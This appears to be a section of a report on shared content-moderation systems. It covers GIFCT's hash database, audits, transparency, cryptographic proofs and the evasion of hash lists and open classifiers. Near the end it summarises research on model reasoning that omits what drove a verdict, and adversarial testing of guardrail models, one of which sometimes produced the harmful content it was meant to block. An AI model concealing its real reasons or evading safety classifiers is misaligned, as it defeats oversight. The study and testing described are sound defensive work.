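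GIFCT published neither the sample sizes nor an error rate, so "very small" could describe quite different results. The companies were also checking their own decisions, and a company that misread the rule when it added an item could easily misread it again. Even a review of 300 randomly chosen entries would be useful. If outside reviewers found no wrong listings among them, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all entries were wrong.

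Errors were slightly more common among hashes with feedback from another member than among those without it. GIFCT took this as support for the feedback tool, but a slight difference could also mean that most disputes concern matters of judgement, or that hashes without feedback contain nearly as many errors as those with it. Without the two error rates, readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

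The feedback tool exposed one clear mistake. After a member questioned two hashes, the company that had added them checked again and found that they belonged to a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit. It then removed the hashes. This correction required a second company to match the video, notice the error and comment on it.

Only about 2% of the hashes in GIFCT's database had feedback from members at the end of 2024 (GIFCT, 2025), and GIFCT's next report gave about the same share for the end of 2025. In both years the vast majority of the feedback expressed agreement, but GIFCT no longer gave the exact share that disagreed.

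### When the original file is gone

GIFCT holds only hashes, so it can't check its members' entries itself. The images and videos stay with the companies that found them, which limits how many organisations handle the material and protects users' privacy. But a GIFCT employee who suspects a wrong listing has to ask the company that added it.

That company may no longer have the file. After removing a post, it keeps the content for a limited time, partly in case the user appeals, and then deletes it to comply with privacy law. Under GIFCT's policy, the hash generally stays in the database so that members can still recognise the item if someone uploads it again. But during the review prompted by the music video, the company removed hashes whose original files it no longer had, "out of an abundance of caution". Deleting hashes that nobody can check removes any wrong entries among them, but it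 could let real propaganda return.

A new match can partly solve the problem. If someone uploads the item to another member's service, that member has a copy to review and can record its opinion. But in the procedure GIFCT describes, the company that added the hash decides whether to remove it, which is difficult if that company has lost access. X has lost access, and in 2022 GIFCT withdrew access from five companies that had used the database without joining. These companies can no longer correct any entries they added.

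START, the terrorism research centre, led GIFCT's 2024 working group on the database and wrote the group's report. GIFCT members and experts from six government and civil society organisations took part in the sessions. START reviewed the inclusion rule and how members used the database. GIFCT says the group's findings included barriers that discourage members from giving feedback.

GIFCT's annual reports describe START's recommendations only as concrete steps on accuracy and transparency. The hash-sharing chapter of the 2025 report doesn't identify which ones GIFCT adopted. About 2% of hashes still had feedback at the end of that year, so any changes hadn't yet visibly increased that share.

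### The audit of NCMEC's list

NCMEC's list has had a much stronger check because NCMEC has the files. In July 2023, it contracted Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large businesses, to audit 325,885 videos and 213,037 images on the list. Concentrix's moderators worked at an NCMEC office in Rochester, New York, for three months and reviewed each item twice. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* reports that they verified 99.99% of the items as child sexual abuse material.

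That leaves about 54 items that the auditors didn't verify. This is a very low number for a list of this size, but a single wrong entry can still cause many removals, as the Colombian cartoon did.

NCMEC chose the auditor, and the moderators used NCMEC's own review system and protocols. Concentrix's site director said NCMEC did not direct the moderators' assessments. The audit is therefore good evidence that NCMEC applied its criteria consistently up to 2023, but weaker evidence about whether those criteria are right. It also didn't test matching, so it doesn't show how often a service mistakes a harmless family photograph for a listed image.

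The same result would be hard to achieve for terrorist material even if GIFCT had every file, because reviewers would disagree more often about which files meet the rule. An audit of its database would need to report those disagreements separately from clear mistakes, such as the music video.

### How one wrong listing spreads

Suppose a reviewer at company A mistakes a music video mocking a militant group for the group's own propaganda and adds it to a shared database. Users upload 100 copies a day to five other services: 40 to B, 30 to C, 20 to D, 8 to E and 2 to F. A service without reviewers deletes every match, while a reviewer who checks each match before deletion recognises the joke nine times out of ten.

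| Services that review matches | Wrong removals per day | Total if the entry stays for 30 days | Total if A deletes the entry after 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3,000 | 200 |
| B and C | 37 | 1,110 | 74 |
| All five | 10 | 300 | 20 |

When only B and C have reviewers, those two services receive 70 of the 100 daily copies but make 7 of the 37 wrong removals. D, E and F make the other 30.

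B's reviewers could protect most of B's users by leaving the video online, but this doesn't help users of other services. If B doesn't tell company A about the mistake, D, E and F will continue to delete 30 copies a day. If B records its disagreement and A deletes the entry after two days, total wrong removals fall from 1,110 to 74. In this example, correcting the entry quickly prevents more mistakes than giving all five services reviewers but leaving the entry in place for a month.

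If no service reviews its matches, appeals may be the only way to discover the error. Users will complain to the service they use, which may not know that other services are receiving complaints about the same video.

Deleting the entry also doesn't restore the 74 posts. GIFCT members see that a hash is gone the next time they access the database, but each service must then find the posts it removed because of that hash. Meta could reverse every removal of the cartoon because it held all the records. With a shared database, those records are spread across companies, and some posts may no longer exist. The Global Network Initiative notes that removed content can be impossible to recover even when it has value as evidence.

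### Correcting a classifier

A developer can't correct a classifier by deleting an entry. Suppose the climbing forum allows climbing with proper equipment, but its classifier keeps flagging posts about bouldering, which is climbing low rocks without ropes, using mats to cushion falls. The forum can change its policy, raise the threshold for flagging posts, retrain its copy of the model or make a list of exceptions.

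Editing the policy is the easiest repair. The forum could add that bouldering over mats counts as climbing with proper equipment. This may be enough if the model was treating ropes as required, but it may do nothing if the model, like PolicyLM-1B, gives the policy's wording little weight. The edit also applies to every future post, so the forum should check that the model still flags posts in which people dare each other to climb buildings and call it bouldering.

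A higher threshold would stop some wrong flags without changing the wording. Suppose the bouldering posts score between 0.2 and 0.3, and posts daring people to do dangerous climbs score between 0.25 and 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.115 to 0.435, the two settings listed for PolicyLM-1B, would clear all the bouldering posts, but the classifier would also miss every dare that scored below 0.435. Deleting a wrong hash causes no such misses, because it leaves the rest of the list unchanged.

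Retraining can fix a fault that new wording doesn't, but it can also make the model worse at applying other rules, as happened in the 2026 test of image classifiers. The forum would need to choose its training examples carefully, because if it used only wrongly flagged bouldering posts, every correct answer would be "allowed", and the model might learn to allow everything, as one model in that test did.

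An exception list is the closest equivalent, for a classifier, to deleting a hash. Meta's ignore banks work this way, and the forum could do something similar by computing a perceptual hash of each wrongly flagged photograph and letting copies through. This wouldn't affect the classifier's other decisions, but it would help only with photographs the forum had already cleared. The classifier could still flag a new photograph of somebody bouldering.

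Whichever repair it chooses, the forum has to test the result. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) announced a workshop with Musubi for 27 October where moderators could try such testing on a small scale. ROOST asked each participant to bring rules on one topic and three to five examples with the answers they considered correct. The plan was to run these on several open models, including PolicyLM, and examine where the models disagreed with the participants or with each other.

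A few examples can reveal a fault, but passing them is weak evidence that a model works. A model that judges 90% of such posts correctly would still get five out of five right about 59% of the time. The forum could build a larger test from its successful appeals and run it after every change to the policy, threshold or model. The test should also include posts that do break the policy, or a model that allowed everything would pass.

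A classifier's past mistakes are harder to undo than those caused by a wrong hash. Meta could find every post it had removed because of the cartoon by looking for matches to one entry. A classifier's mistakes on bouldering might involve hundreds of different photographs and descriptions, and nothing in the records would connect them. The forum could find them only by running the repaired classifier on the posts it had removed, if it had kept them.

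The forum's repairs also affect only its own copy of the model. It can send the developer examples of the fault, and the developer may train a corrected version, but other services will have the fault until they install that version or make their own repairs. If 100 services use the model and 40 update in the first month, the other 60 may still be flagging bouldering posts. With a shared hash list, company A can delete the song's entry once, and every service that keeps its list up to date will stop matching the song.

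Services can have good reasons to delay an update. A new version may need different thresholds and policy wording, and it can do worse on some subjects, as CoPE-B-A4B did on sexual content. Updating to fix one fault could therefore introduce another. If a service records the model version, policy text and threshold behind each removal, it can at least identify which decisions to recheck when someone discovers a fault.

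## What outsiders can check

A service that records the model version, policy and threshold behind each removal can recheck its own decisions, but people outside the service rarely see those records. Outsiders may want to check a shared moderation system's rules, the entries on its list, its error rate, how services use it, and how someone can appeal. An operator can disclose one of these without disclosing the rest. For example, anyone can read GIFCT's inclusion rule, but the public can't find out whether a particular video is in the database.

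### What GIFCT publishes

The table compares what GIFCT discloses about its database, in its 2025 report and on its website, with what it leaves out.

| | What GIFCT publishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The inclusion rule, the labels and a code of conduct for members | How each company's reviewers interpret the rule |
| Entries | Counts of hashes and distinct items, with shares for each label and attack | The hashes, the items and the company that added each one |
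| Error rate | The share of hashes with feedback, and a statement that most of it is positive | An error rate from a random sample, and the number of hashes members removed |
| Use | The companies that have connected or are connecting | The number of matches, how many a person reviewed, and how many led to removals |
| Appeals | A requirement that members let users appeal | The number of appeals and their results |

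GIFCT alone can't supply the missing information on how members use the database, because matching takes place on their own systems. It requires members to publish regular transparency reports, but these need only include "numbers of takedowns in general". A company could report removing 40,000 terrorist posts without saying how many of those removals began with a match in the shared database.

GIFCT also leaves appeals to its members. Its description of the database mentions a way for companies to dispute an entry but none for the public. A user can appeal to the service that removed a post, and the service may then question the hash. The user can't see whether it did, because only GIFCT and participating members can see feedback on hashes, according to GIFCT (2025).

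Outsiders can at least check whether the published figures agree with each other, and some don't. GIFCT reports that members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025 and that the database has grown by about the same number since its previous report. Both figures can be right only if members removed almost no hashes, yet GIFCT lists four reasons members remove them. It doesn't publish the number removed, so readers can't tell which figure is wrong.

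The figures on disputed entries are harder to follow. In 2022, about 6% of the hashes with feedback were disputed as falling outside the inclusion rule. GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2024) put that share below 0.01%, which would be fewer than five of about 45,000 hashes. It counted another 5% as disputes over labels. Members may have removed the disputed entries, or GIFCT may have classified the disputes differently. GIFCT didn't explain the change, and its next two reports gave no such breakdown.

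Another disclosure has lapsed. GIFCT stated that no government had formally requested data or access to hashed content in 2023. The hash-sharing chapters in its next two reports contain no similar statement, so readers can no longer tell whether a government has made such a request.

### The complaints of 2019 and 2020

GIFCT's first transparency report, in July 2019, divided a database of more than 200,000 hashes into five types of content. Glorification of terrorist acts accounted for 85.5%. Just Security's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism’s ‘Transparency Report’ Raises More Questions* responded that outsiders still knew almost nothing about what was in the database, how often it led to mistaken flags, or how often users appealed.

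Just Security asked GIFCT to break down the database entries by terrorist group, disclose any government role in finding or labelling content, and accept a continuing outside audit of error rates. It also asked members to say whether they deleted matches automatically and how many posts they removed. After the Christchurch attack, YouTube suspended human review to remove copies of the video faster, and it deleted some news reports too. Just Security therefore asked for a published case study after each such emergency.

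The Counter Extremism Project wants laws to make companies remove terrorist content. In *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*, it pointed out that GIFCT had publicised the database's growth from 40,000 to 200,000 hashes without revealing how much content members had found, blocked or removed. It also objected that members didn't have to act on a match.

Just Security feared too many removals and the Counter Extremism Project too few, but both needed to know what members did with their matches. To settle their disagreement, a count of removals would need to come with results from appeals or an audit, because 10,000 removals could all be copies of propaganda or could include 3,000 news reports.

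In 2020, 15 organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told GIFCT's four founding companies that they would not apply to join its advisory committee. In a letter published by the Association for Progressive Communications, they said the database "cannot be objectively evaluated". GIFCT usually replied that the database held only hashes, so there was no content to review. The signatories rejected this because companies still used the hashes to decide what people could post. They asked GIFCT to accept an external audit and to keep an up-to-date collection of the listed material, or have each member keep its own.

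The signatories also warned that automated removals were destroying evidence of war crimes. One of them, the Syrian Archive, preserves videos that document abuses in Syria. According to Just Security, the Archive had reported that YouTube's automated tools removed more than 100,000 of its videos. This is strong evidence that automated moderation can remove valuable records on a large scale, but it doesn't establish that GIFCT's hashes caused those removals, since YouTube also had its own tools.

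Courtney Radsch worked at the Committee to Protect Journalists, one of the signatories, and wrote about the same problem in Just Security later that year. Companies had argued that EU privacy law stopped them from keeping a collection of the listed content. Radsch wanted lawmakers to correct that view and reconcile privacy with independent review. She also asked GIFCT to name the companies with access to the database, report in more detail, and keep old transparency reports online instead of replacing them.

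Radsch pressed for independent audits from inside the GIFCT Transparency Working Group, which representatives of Microsoft and the OECD co-led. She also recalled asking New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, how much legitimate journalism and human rights documentation it was acceptable to lose while eradicating extremist content, but Ardern didn't answer.

### The 2021 assessment and what followed

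In December 2020, GIFCT commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess its effect on human rights. BSR's *Human Rights Assessment*, which GIFCT published in July 2021, made 47 recommendations. Nearly everyone BSR consulted agreed that someone outside GIFCT should review the database, but they disagreed about how, because GIFCT doesn't have the original files.

BSR described three ways reviewers could check the hashes. Each company could keep the content behind its hashes for reviewers to examine, GIFCT could build a central collection, or reviewers could compare the hashes with a separate body of known terrorist content, such as one held by Tech Against Terrorism. BSR considered the comparison easiest in the short term, but it would be a weak test of the entries most likely to be wrong. A match with Tech Against Terrorism's collection would give reviewers some reason to trust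 a hash, but without a match they wouldn't know whether the item was a harmless music video or propaganda that Tech Against Terrorism hadn't collected.

BSR also wanted reviewers to be able to challenge and remove entries, and proposed that when several members disputed a hash, the database would automatically block it until GIFCT had checked it. Approved researchers would get access through GNET. Companies using the database would publish how many posts they flagged and removed because of it, how many users appealed and how many of those appeals succeeded. BSR suggested counting appeals over journalistic, documentary and artistic posts separately, which could have shown how often matching removed the kind of content critics worried about.

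These figures would also help settle a disagreement about how small companies handle matches. Critics feared that small companies would delete every match because they had no reviewers. But people familiar with such companies told BSR that many lacked the technology to remove matches automatically, so a person had to look at each one. Both accounts could be true of different companies, and only the companies can provide the data to show which is more common.

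In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021), GIFCT welcomed the recommendations as concrete actions it could take. Its executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, wrote in *HRIA Response Letter* (2021) that companies using the database had to have an adequate appeals mechanism.

By the end of 2022, GIFCT had adopted a human rights policy and written human rights commitments into its other governing documents. These were the only two recommendations it marked as completed that year. It listed another 21 as in progress. One was to develop measures of how members use the database, which it put off discussing until 2023. The list didn't include outside review of the entries or access for researchers.

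GIFCT has since acted on several of the complaints. It explains in writing and in a video how the database works, and it names the companies that use it. The page for its *2023 Annual & Transparency Report* links to reports from earlier years, as Radsch had asked. GIFCT also had START review the database in 2024, but the review was not an audit of the entries.

The requests that would let outsiders judge the database's accuracy and effects were still open in the 2025 report. GIFCT reported no outside audit of entries, no researcher access to the listed content, and no figures on removals or appeals. GIFCT's *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (May 2026) promised specific measures of how effective its technical tools are. GIFCT was also preparing a review of its progress in the five years since BSR's assessment.

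### Reasons for secrecy

Hosting terrorist content is illegal in many countries, so a collection built for auditors could expose its owner to prosecution. BSR notes that US law generally lets companies keep removed content for only 90 days unless the authorities ask them to preserve it or obtain a warrant. Some of the people BSR consulted warned that a central collection would attract attackers and create serious privacy risks. BSR recommended that GIFCT campaign for legal exceptions that would let companies keep content that is useful as evidence.

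Publishing the hashes themselves could expose images and help propagandists evade detection. BSR warned that even if only counts were published, a government might see a low number of hashes and press companies to add more.

These are good reasons to withhold the files and the hashes, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of successful appeals. Outside auditors have also examined material that is illegal to possess, as Concentrix did at NCMEC's office.

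In its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, which the Tech Coalition commissioned, BSR suggested giving some information to the public and more sensitive information only to selected outsiders. Lantern's members share signals about accounts, so full disclosure could expose people's identities or help offenders manipulate the system. It could also draw legal scrutiny that deterred companies from joining, or encourage governments to demand user data. BSR suggested that the Tech Coalition consider reporting how many signals proved unsubstantiated, how many accounts companies had removed by mistake, and how the programme had responded to government requests.

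Under such an arrangement, the public might see that companies had wrongly removed 300 accounts, while approved auditors examined a sample of the cases. A person who lost an account would need to know the reason for the removal and have a way to dispute it. That person could not learn from the public total or the auditors' report which signal had caused the removal.

Selective disclosure lets a chosen group check little if the operator decides what the group sees and whom it may tell, as the experience of GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee shows. The committee's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023) calls GIFCT's transparency reports very informative but describes them as summaries of activities and says they should also discuss problems. The committee also complained that GIFCT sometimes left it out of important decisions, such as which companies to admit, and hadn't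 consulted it on the choice of a new executive director despite repeated requests. Its chair attended board meetings but could share only limited information with the other members.

BSR cited GIFCT as an example of effective transparency and credited its detailed reports, its video and its consultations with helping to gain people's trust. BSR had worked with GIFCT for years, so that judgement warrants some caution. People may also trust a database more after learning how it works, even though they still can't check its entries.

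### Proving facts about a secret list

Cryptography can let outsiders check some facts about an unpublished list. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, studied systems that compare users' images on encrypted services with a list of known child abuse material. In private hash matching, users don't learn what is on the list, and the service learns nothing about images that don't match. So users have to trust that nobody has added political cartoons or other lawful pictures to the list.

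Scheffler and colleagues designed methods for three public checks. Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, and users can confirm that the service uses the certified version. The operator can prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list. Users can eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their images.

An example with small numbers shows how the second check is possible. Suppose the list contains two hashes, 3 and 7. The operator chooses a secret number, 5, raises each hash to the fifth power, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder. The operator then publishes the disguised values, 13 and 17.

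A newspaper then asks whether its cartoon, whose hash is 6, is on the list. The operator disguises 6 in the same way and gets 2. With these numbers, different hashes always produce different disguised values, so the absence of 2 from the published list shows that the cartoon isn't on it.

| Item | Hash | Disguised value | In the published list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First listed image | 3 | 13 | Yes |
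| Second listed image | 7 | 17 | Yes |
| Newspaper's cartoon | 6 | 2 | No |

The operator could cheat by using a different secret number for the cartoon than for the list. To prevent this, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it used the same number for both without revealing that number. Anyone could find the number 5 by trying each possibility, but real systems use numbers far too large for this to work.

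A proof like this could let a police force's critics confirm that a shared list didn't include a cartoon like the one Meta wrongly banked in Colombia. But the check only works for pictures somebody thinks to ask about, and in this simple form it covers only one exact hash. A system that accepts near-copies could still flag the cartoon if a listed hash were close enough, so the operator would have to prove that no entry fell within the matching threshold. The operator would also have to restrict who could ask about what, or propagandists could use the proofs to find out whether their own videos were listed.

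Such a proof cannot establish that a listed video is terrorist propaganda. Someone has to watch the video and apply the inclusion rule. Outside groups could do the same kind of review before certifying a list of child abuse images, if the list's operator keeps the files. To review GIFCT's database, they would first need access to files that are scattered across its members or no longer exist.

### What open weights reveal

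Anyone can test an open classifier on as many posts as they like, but nobody outside GIFCT's membership can test its database this way. Outsiders still can't tell from the model alone how a particular service uses it. The table covers the same five objects for open classifiers, with training examples in place of entries.

| | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden unless someone discloses it |
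|---|---|---|
| Rules | Any policy text that the developer or service publishes | A service's private changes to that text |
| Training examples | How the finished model judges new posts | The examples and the labels the developer gave them |
| Error rate | Errors on the tester's own posts | Errors on the posts a service receives |
| Use | The model's output under settings the tester chooses | The service's threshold, its use of reviewers and its removal counts |
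| Appeals | The procedure, if the service describes it | The number of appeals and their results |

A researcher could write 500 pairs of posts that are identical except for the religion they mention and run them through a classifier. If the classifier flagged 60 posts about one religion and 30 about the other, that would be good evidence of unequal treatment. Other researchers could download the same classifier and repeat the test. Critics of GIFCT's database have had to infer a similar imbalance from its inclusion rule and a few published percentages.

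The test wouldn't show why the model treated the posts differently. The cause might be the developer's choice of training examples, the labels reviewers gave them, or something the underlying language model learned earlier. A model's weights are billions of numbers, which a researcher can't read the way an auditor reads a list of files.

Outsiders who test an open safety classifier and find an imbalance in its scores can't tell from the test how many people the imbalance affected. One service might delete every flagged post, while another might send the same posts to reviewers who clear most of them. Even an outsider who reproduces a post's score exactly won't know whether it crossed either service's threshold.

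An open classifier can leave users with less protection than GIFCT does in one respect. GIFCT requires its members to accept appeals and publish transparency reports, even if those reports omit the most useful figures. The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss-safeguard requires neither. A service can use the model to delete thousands of posts without telling anyone which model it used, unless the law requires disclosure.

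Each time a service changed its model, policy or threshold, it could publish a dated cryptographic hash of the new settings. If a user later disputed a removal, an auditor could ask for the original settings and check them against the published hash, so the service couldn't quietly rewrite its policy to justify the removal. The service could still have judged the post with a different model from the one it declared, so the auditor would also need its decision records.

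### Whether displayed reasoning explains a verdict

gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, which seems to give users something a hash match can't: an explanation. But besides the invented material that OpenAI warned about, a persuasive explanation may leave out what actually produced the verdict.

Researchers at Anthropic measured this kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both are older, general-purpose models, and the questions weren't about moderation, so a safety classifier's rate could be quite different. Still, the results are a strong reason not to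 accept written reasoning as proof of why a model flagged a post.

With open weights, a user or researcher can test a classifier's explanation of its verdict. Suppose the climbing forum's classifier flags a post about bouldering and cites the rule against dares. A tester could delete that rule from the policy and run the post again. If the model still flagged the post, the rule wasn't necessary for the verdict, although another rule might also have covered the post. The tester could then restore the rule and replace the word "bouldering" with "climbing". If that cleared the post, the model was probably reacting to the word. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, the tester should run each version several times, and should also try other posts. The tester also needs the forum's exact policy and model version, which a user doesn't have if the forum sends only a notice that the post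 broke the rules.

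## Altered content and deliberate evasion

Anyone with access to an open classifier can repeatedly edit a post and rerun the model to look for a version it misses. Evasion predates open classifiers, though, and services that use hash lists have dealt with it for years.

Prohibited content can get past a shared hash list in four ways. A program may compress or resize a listed picture without anyone intending to hide it. Someone may alter a listed item on purpose so that it no longer matches. The material may be new, so nobody has listed it. Or someone may post a listed item on a service that doesn't check uploads and share links to it elsewhere.

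| What happens | Can a hash list find the content? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compression, resizing or cropping | Usually, with perceptual hashes, though cropping can prevent a match | Adding the changed copy's hash |
| Deliberate alteration of a listed item | Sometimes, and more reliably once a member has listed that version | A classifier or a reviewer |
| Wholly new material | No | A classifier or user reports |
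| A move to a service that doesn't check | Not on that service | Listing the link, or persuading the host to check uploads |

Cropping a picture changes its hash by the same amount whether the aim is to fit a phone screen or to avoid detection. Engineers can test a hash against ordinary changes in advance because those changes are predictable, but someone trying to avoid a match can see what a service removed and try something else. Machine-learning models that compare what pictures show can tolerate larger changes than perceptual hashes, though Cole notes that they need more computing power.

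### Christchurch and the incident protocol

After the Christchurch attack on 15 March 2019, people reposted the gunman's livestream in large numbers, often with small changes that prevented exact hashes from matching. GIFCT's members shared hashes for about 800 visually distinct items.

The following month, Australia made it a crime for internet companies to fail to report or remove such footage. This gave companies a stronger reason to find altered copies, but it also meant that police could receive reports of the same video from many companies. Perceptual hashes can help by grouping near-copies.

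GIFCT's members also set up a shared channel for news of attacks and wrote the Content Incident Protocol. They first activated the protocol in October 2019, after a man livestreamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. An activation alerts all members and lets them add hashes of the attacker's footage. Before ending an activation, GIFCT considers how much time has passed and whether people are still trying to upload new versions. Members can keep adding hashes afterwards.

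Material about an attack can circulate for years afterward. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs flagged 974 web addresses for suspected extremist content in 2024. RNZ (2025), the country's public broadcaster, reported that more than a third of the content the department referred related to the Christchurch attacks. Some of this could be new material praising the gunman, so the figure doesn't show how often copies of his video evaded hash matching.

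### Buffalo and copies on other services

On 14 May 2022, a gunman livestreamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on Twitch. GIFCT kept its protocol active for just under 26 hours. GIFCT's *Debrief on Buffalo, New York CIP Activation* (2022) reports that members added about 870 visually distinct items in that time, about 740 images and 130 videos. GIFCT took this as evidence of "significant adversarial attempts" to produce variants.

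Twitch stopped the broadcast within two minutes after the violence began, but someone had already recorded it. The Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT's Effectiveness In Curbing Extremist Content Online In Question* reports that the video spread to Facebook, Twitter and other platforms and soon passed three million views. The group doesn't separate views on GIFCT members' services from views elsewhere. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who advises the group, said the industry had repeated its 2019 failure. GIFCT's account is more favourable, saying that New York's attorney general and the British regulator Ofcom both investigated and found the collective response notable.

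Both accounts could be right, because members can remove many copies while a copy on another service continues to attract viewers. A user could also post a link to that copy on a member's service. GIFCT had planned to list hashes of such links and to add PDF manifestos, but hadn't finished either when the attack happened. For the manifestos, Thorley later described a type of hash used to compare the text inside documents.

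A hashed link helps only until someone posts the video at a new address. A more lasting solution is for the host to check its own uploads. In 2024, the video hosts Vimeo and Streamable and the link-shortening service Bitly joined GIFCT. Vimeo and Bitly appear on GIFCT's list of services that have connected or are connecting to the database, but Streamable does not.

### What the counts measure

GIFCT defines a distinct item as a cluster of files that a person would see as identical or nearly identical. For each of seven attacks, the table shows the number of distinct items that members shared in response and the number of hashes under that attack's label at the end of 2025. The Christchurch response came before the protocol, so its count may cover a different length of time from the others.

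| Attack | Distinct items shared during the response | Hashes with the label, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, 2019 | about 800 | 90,772 |
| Halle, 2019 | 36 | 32,258 |
| Glendale, Arizona, 2020 | 198 | 572 |
| Buffalo, 2022 | about 870 | 46,280 |
| Udaipur, 2022 | about 54 | 119,764 |
| Memphis, 2022 | 49 | 3,703 |
| Louisville, 2023 | 1 | 3 |

Udaipur has more than twice as many hashes as Buffalo, although Buffalo had 16 times as many distinct items. GIFCT (2022) reported that members added about 54 distinct videos of the Udaipur killing, and no still images, during the 23-hour response. By GIFCT's next transparency report, which covered the period to the end of October 2022, the Udaipur label made up 10.27% of the database, or about 216,000 hashes.

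GIFCT doesn't explain this growth. Members may have found many more versions, or they may have hashed individual frames, which PDQ supports. A two-minute video sampled at 15 frames per second produces 1,800 frames, so 54 such videos would produce 97,200 hashes without anyone making a new version.

The Udaipur label has since shrunk, from about 207,000 hashes at the end of 2023 to about 121,000 a year later. GIFCT reported that members reviewed their hashes in 2024 and removed those they no longer needed, which may account for the drop. The Glendale label also shrank. GIFCT's *Update on Glendale, AZ Shooting* (2020) counted just under 1,200 hashes for its 198 videos, more than twice the number left at the end of 2025. A label can therefore grow or shrink because of how members maintain the database, even if the amount of material in circulation stays the same.

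The whole database averages about six hashes per distinct item, probably for more than one reason. Members run several algorithms on the same file, and Facebook said in 2019 that it hashed terrorist propaganda with a variety of techniques. Every re-encoded copy also has its own exact hash, which raises the number of hashes but not the number of distinct items. The Glendale videos also averaged about six hashes each, but the figure for the Udaipur label was far from that average.

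None of these counts measures how widely a video spread. Members would list one distinct item if people uploaded the same unaltered video a million times, but could list 870 if 870 people each posted a different edit once. GIFCT cautions that its Buffalo count doesn't show how many people saw the footage or how often it was uploaded. The count also leaves out versions that members failed to find, which would be the best evidence of successful evasion.

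### Attacks without a file to match

GIFCT activated its incident procedure 14 times in 2025, but only two of those activations, for stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, Russia, allowed members to share hashes of the attacker's footage. In the other 12, GIFCT could use the procedure to send members information such as threat briefings, but members had no attacker footage to match through it.

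GIFCT also doesn't accept bystanders' footage of attacks, because its rule covers only content that terrorists and violent extremists produce. Fabricated footage is a newer problem, and widespread concern about AI-generated content around attacks helped shape the review that led to GIFCT's current procedure. An invented video of an attack has no original in the database, so the first service to receive it must rely on a classifier, a user report or a reviewer to detect it. Once a service has identified the video, hash matching can find copies if the video meets the inclusion rule.

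### Whether secrecy protects a detector

Facebook published PDQ in 2019 so that smaller companies and nonprofits could use it and different hash-sharing systems could work together. Because the algorithm is public, anyone can measure how much an edit changes a picture's hash. But they can't learn from the algorithm which pictures are on a list or what threshold a service uses.

Services still use PDQ seven years after Facebook released it, so a matching system can remain useful after its algorithm becomes public, though publication may still have had drawbacks. At the time of the release, Facebook was also working with four American universities on detecting deliberately manipulated photos and videos, which suggests that it didn't expect PDQ to solve that problem.

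An open classifier exposes more because the model itself is public. A live service can record every attempt to get past its classifier, because each one is an upload, and users can lose their accounts for repeated attempts. Someone who has downloaded the model can make as many attempts as they like in private.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of altered versions of a post. A person who tries one version on a live service has a 5% chance of getting it past the classifier. If they first test 50 versions on a downloaded copy of the classifier, and the results are independent, the chance of finding at least one that passes is about 92%. Similar versions would often fail together, so the real chance would probably be lower, but private testing would still give the person a large advantage.

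Defenders can test an open model privately too, and they can publish what they find. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested only open models because commercial terms of service restrict this kind of testing. Before publication, he notified organisations that used the models, and he withheld the detailed prompts. A service can also retrain its copy of an open model or change its policy, so that its detector differs from the public version an adversary practises on.

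Keeping a classifier closed would slow adversaries, although they could still learn from what a service removes. It would also prevent many independent tests, and the model's users might then learn about a weakness only after someone had exploited it. The case for openness is therefore strongest when services use the test results and adapt the model. A service that runs the public version with its default settings benefits less from the tests and is fully exposed to adversaries who study that version.

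### How open models did on new prompts

Young used 1,445 prompts to test ten models that screen requests to chatbots. About 1,300 came from public datasets, and he wrote the other 145 for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the best overall accuracy at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

Part of this gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a model that allowed everything would have scored about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set. The last two columns of the table remove most of this effect by estimating the share of harmful prompts each model caught, assuming it was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets.

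| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | about 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 83% | about 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |

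The three most accurate models did much worse on new prompts even after this adjustment. LlamaGuard-3-8B appeared to drop by 26 points, but it caught few harmful prompts in either set. Young's conclusion that every model got substantially worse is therefore too strong.

He also recommends judging models mainly by how well they handle new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that measure, with a gap of only 6.5 points. But a small gap is useful only if the model also catches most harmful prompts, and this one missed about half of them in both sets. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the harmful content it was supposed to block.

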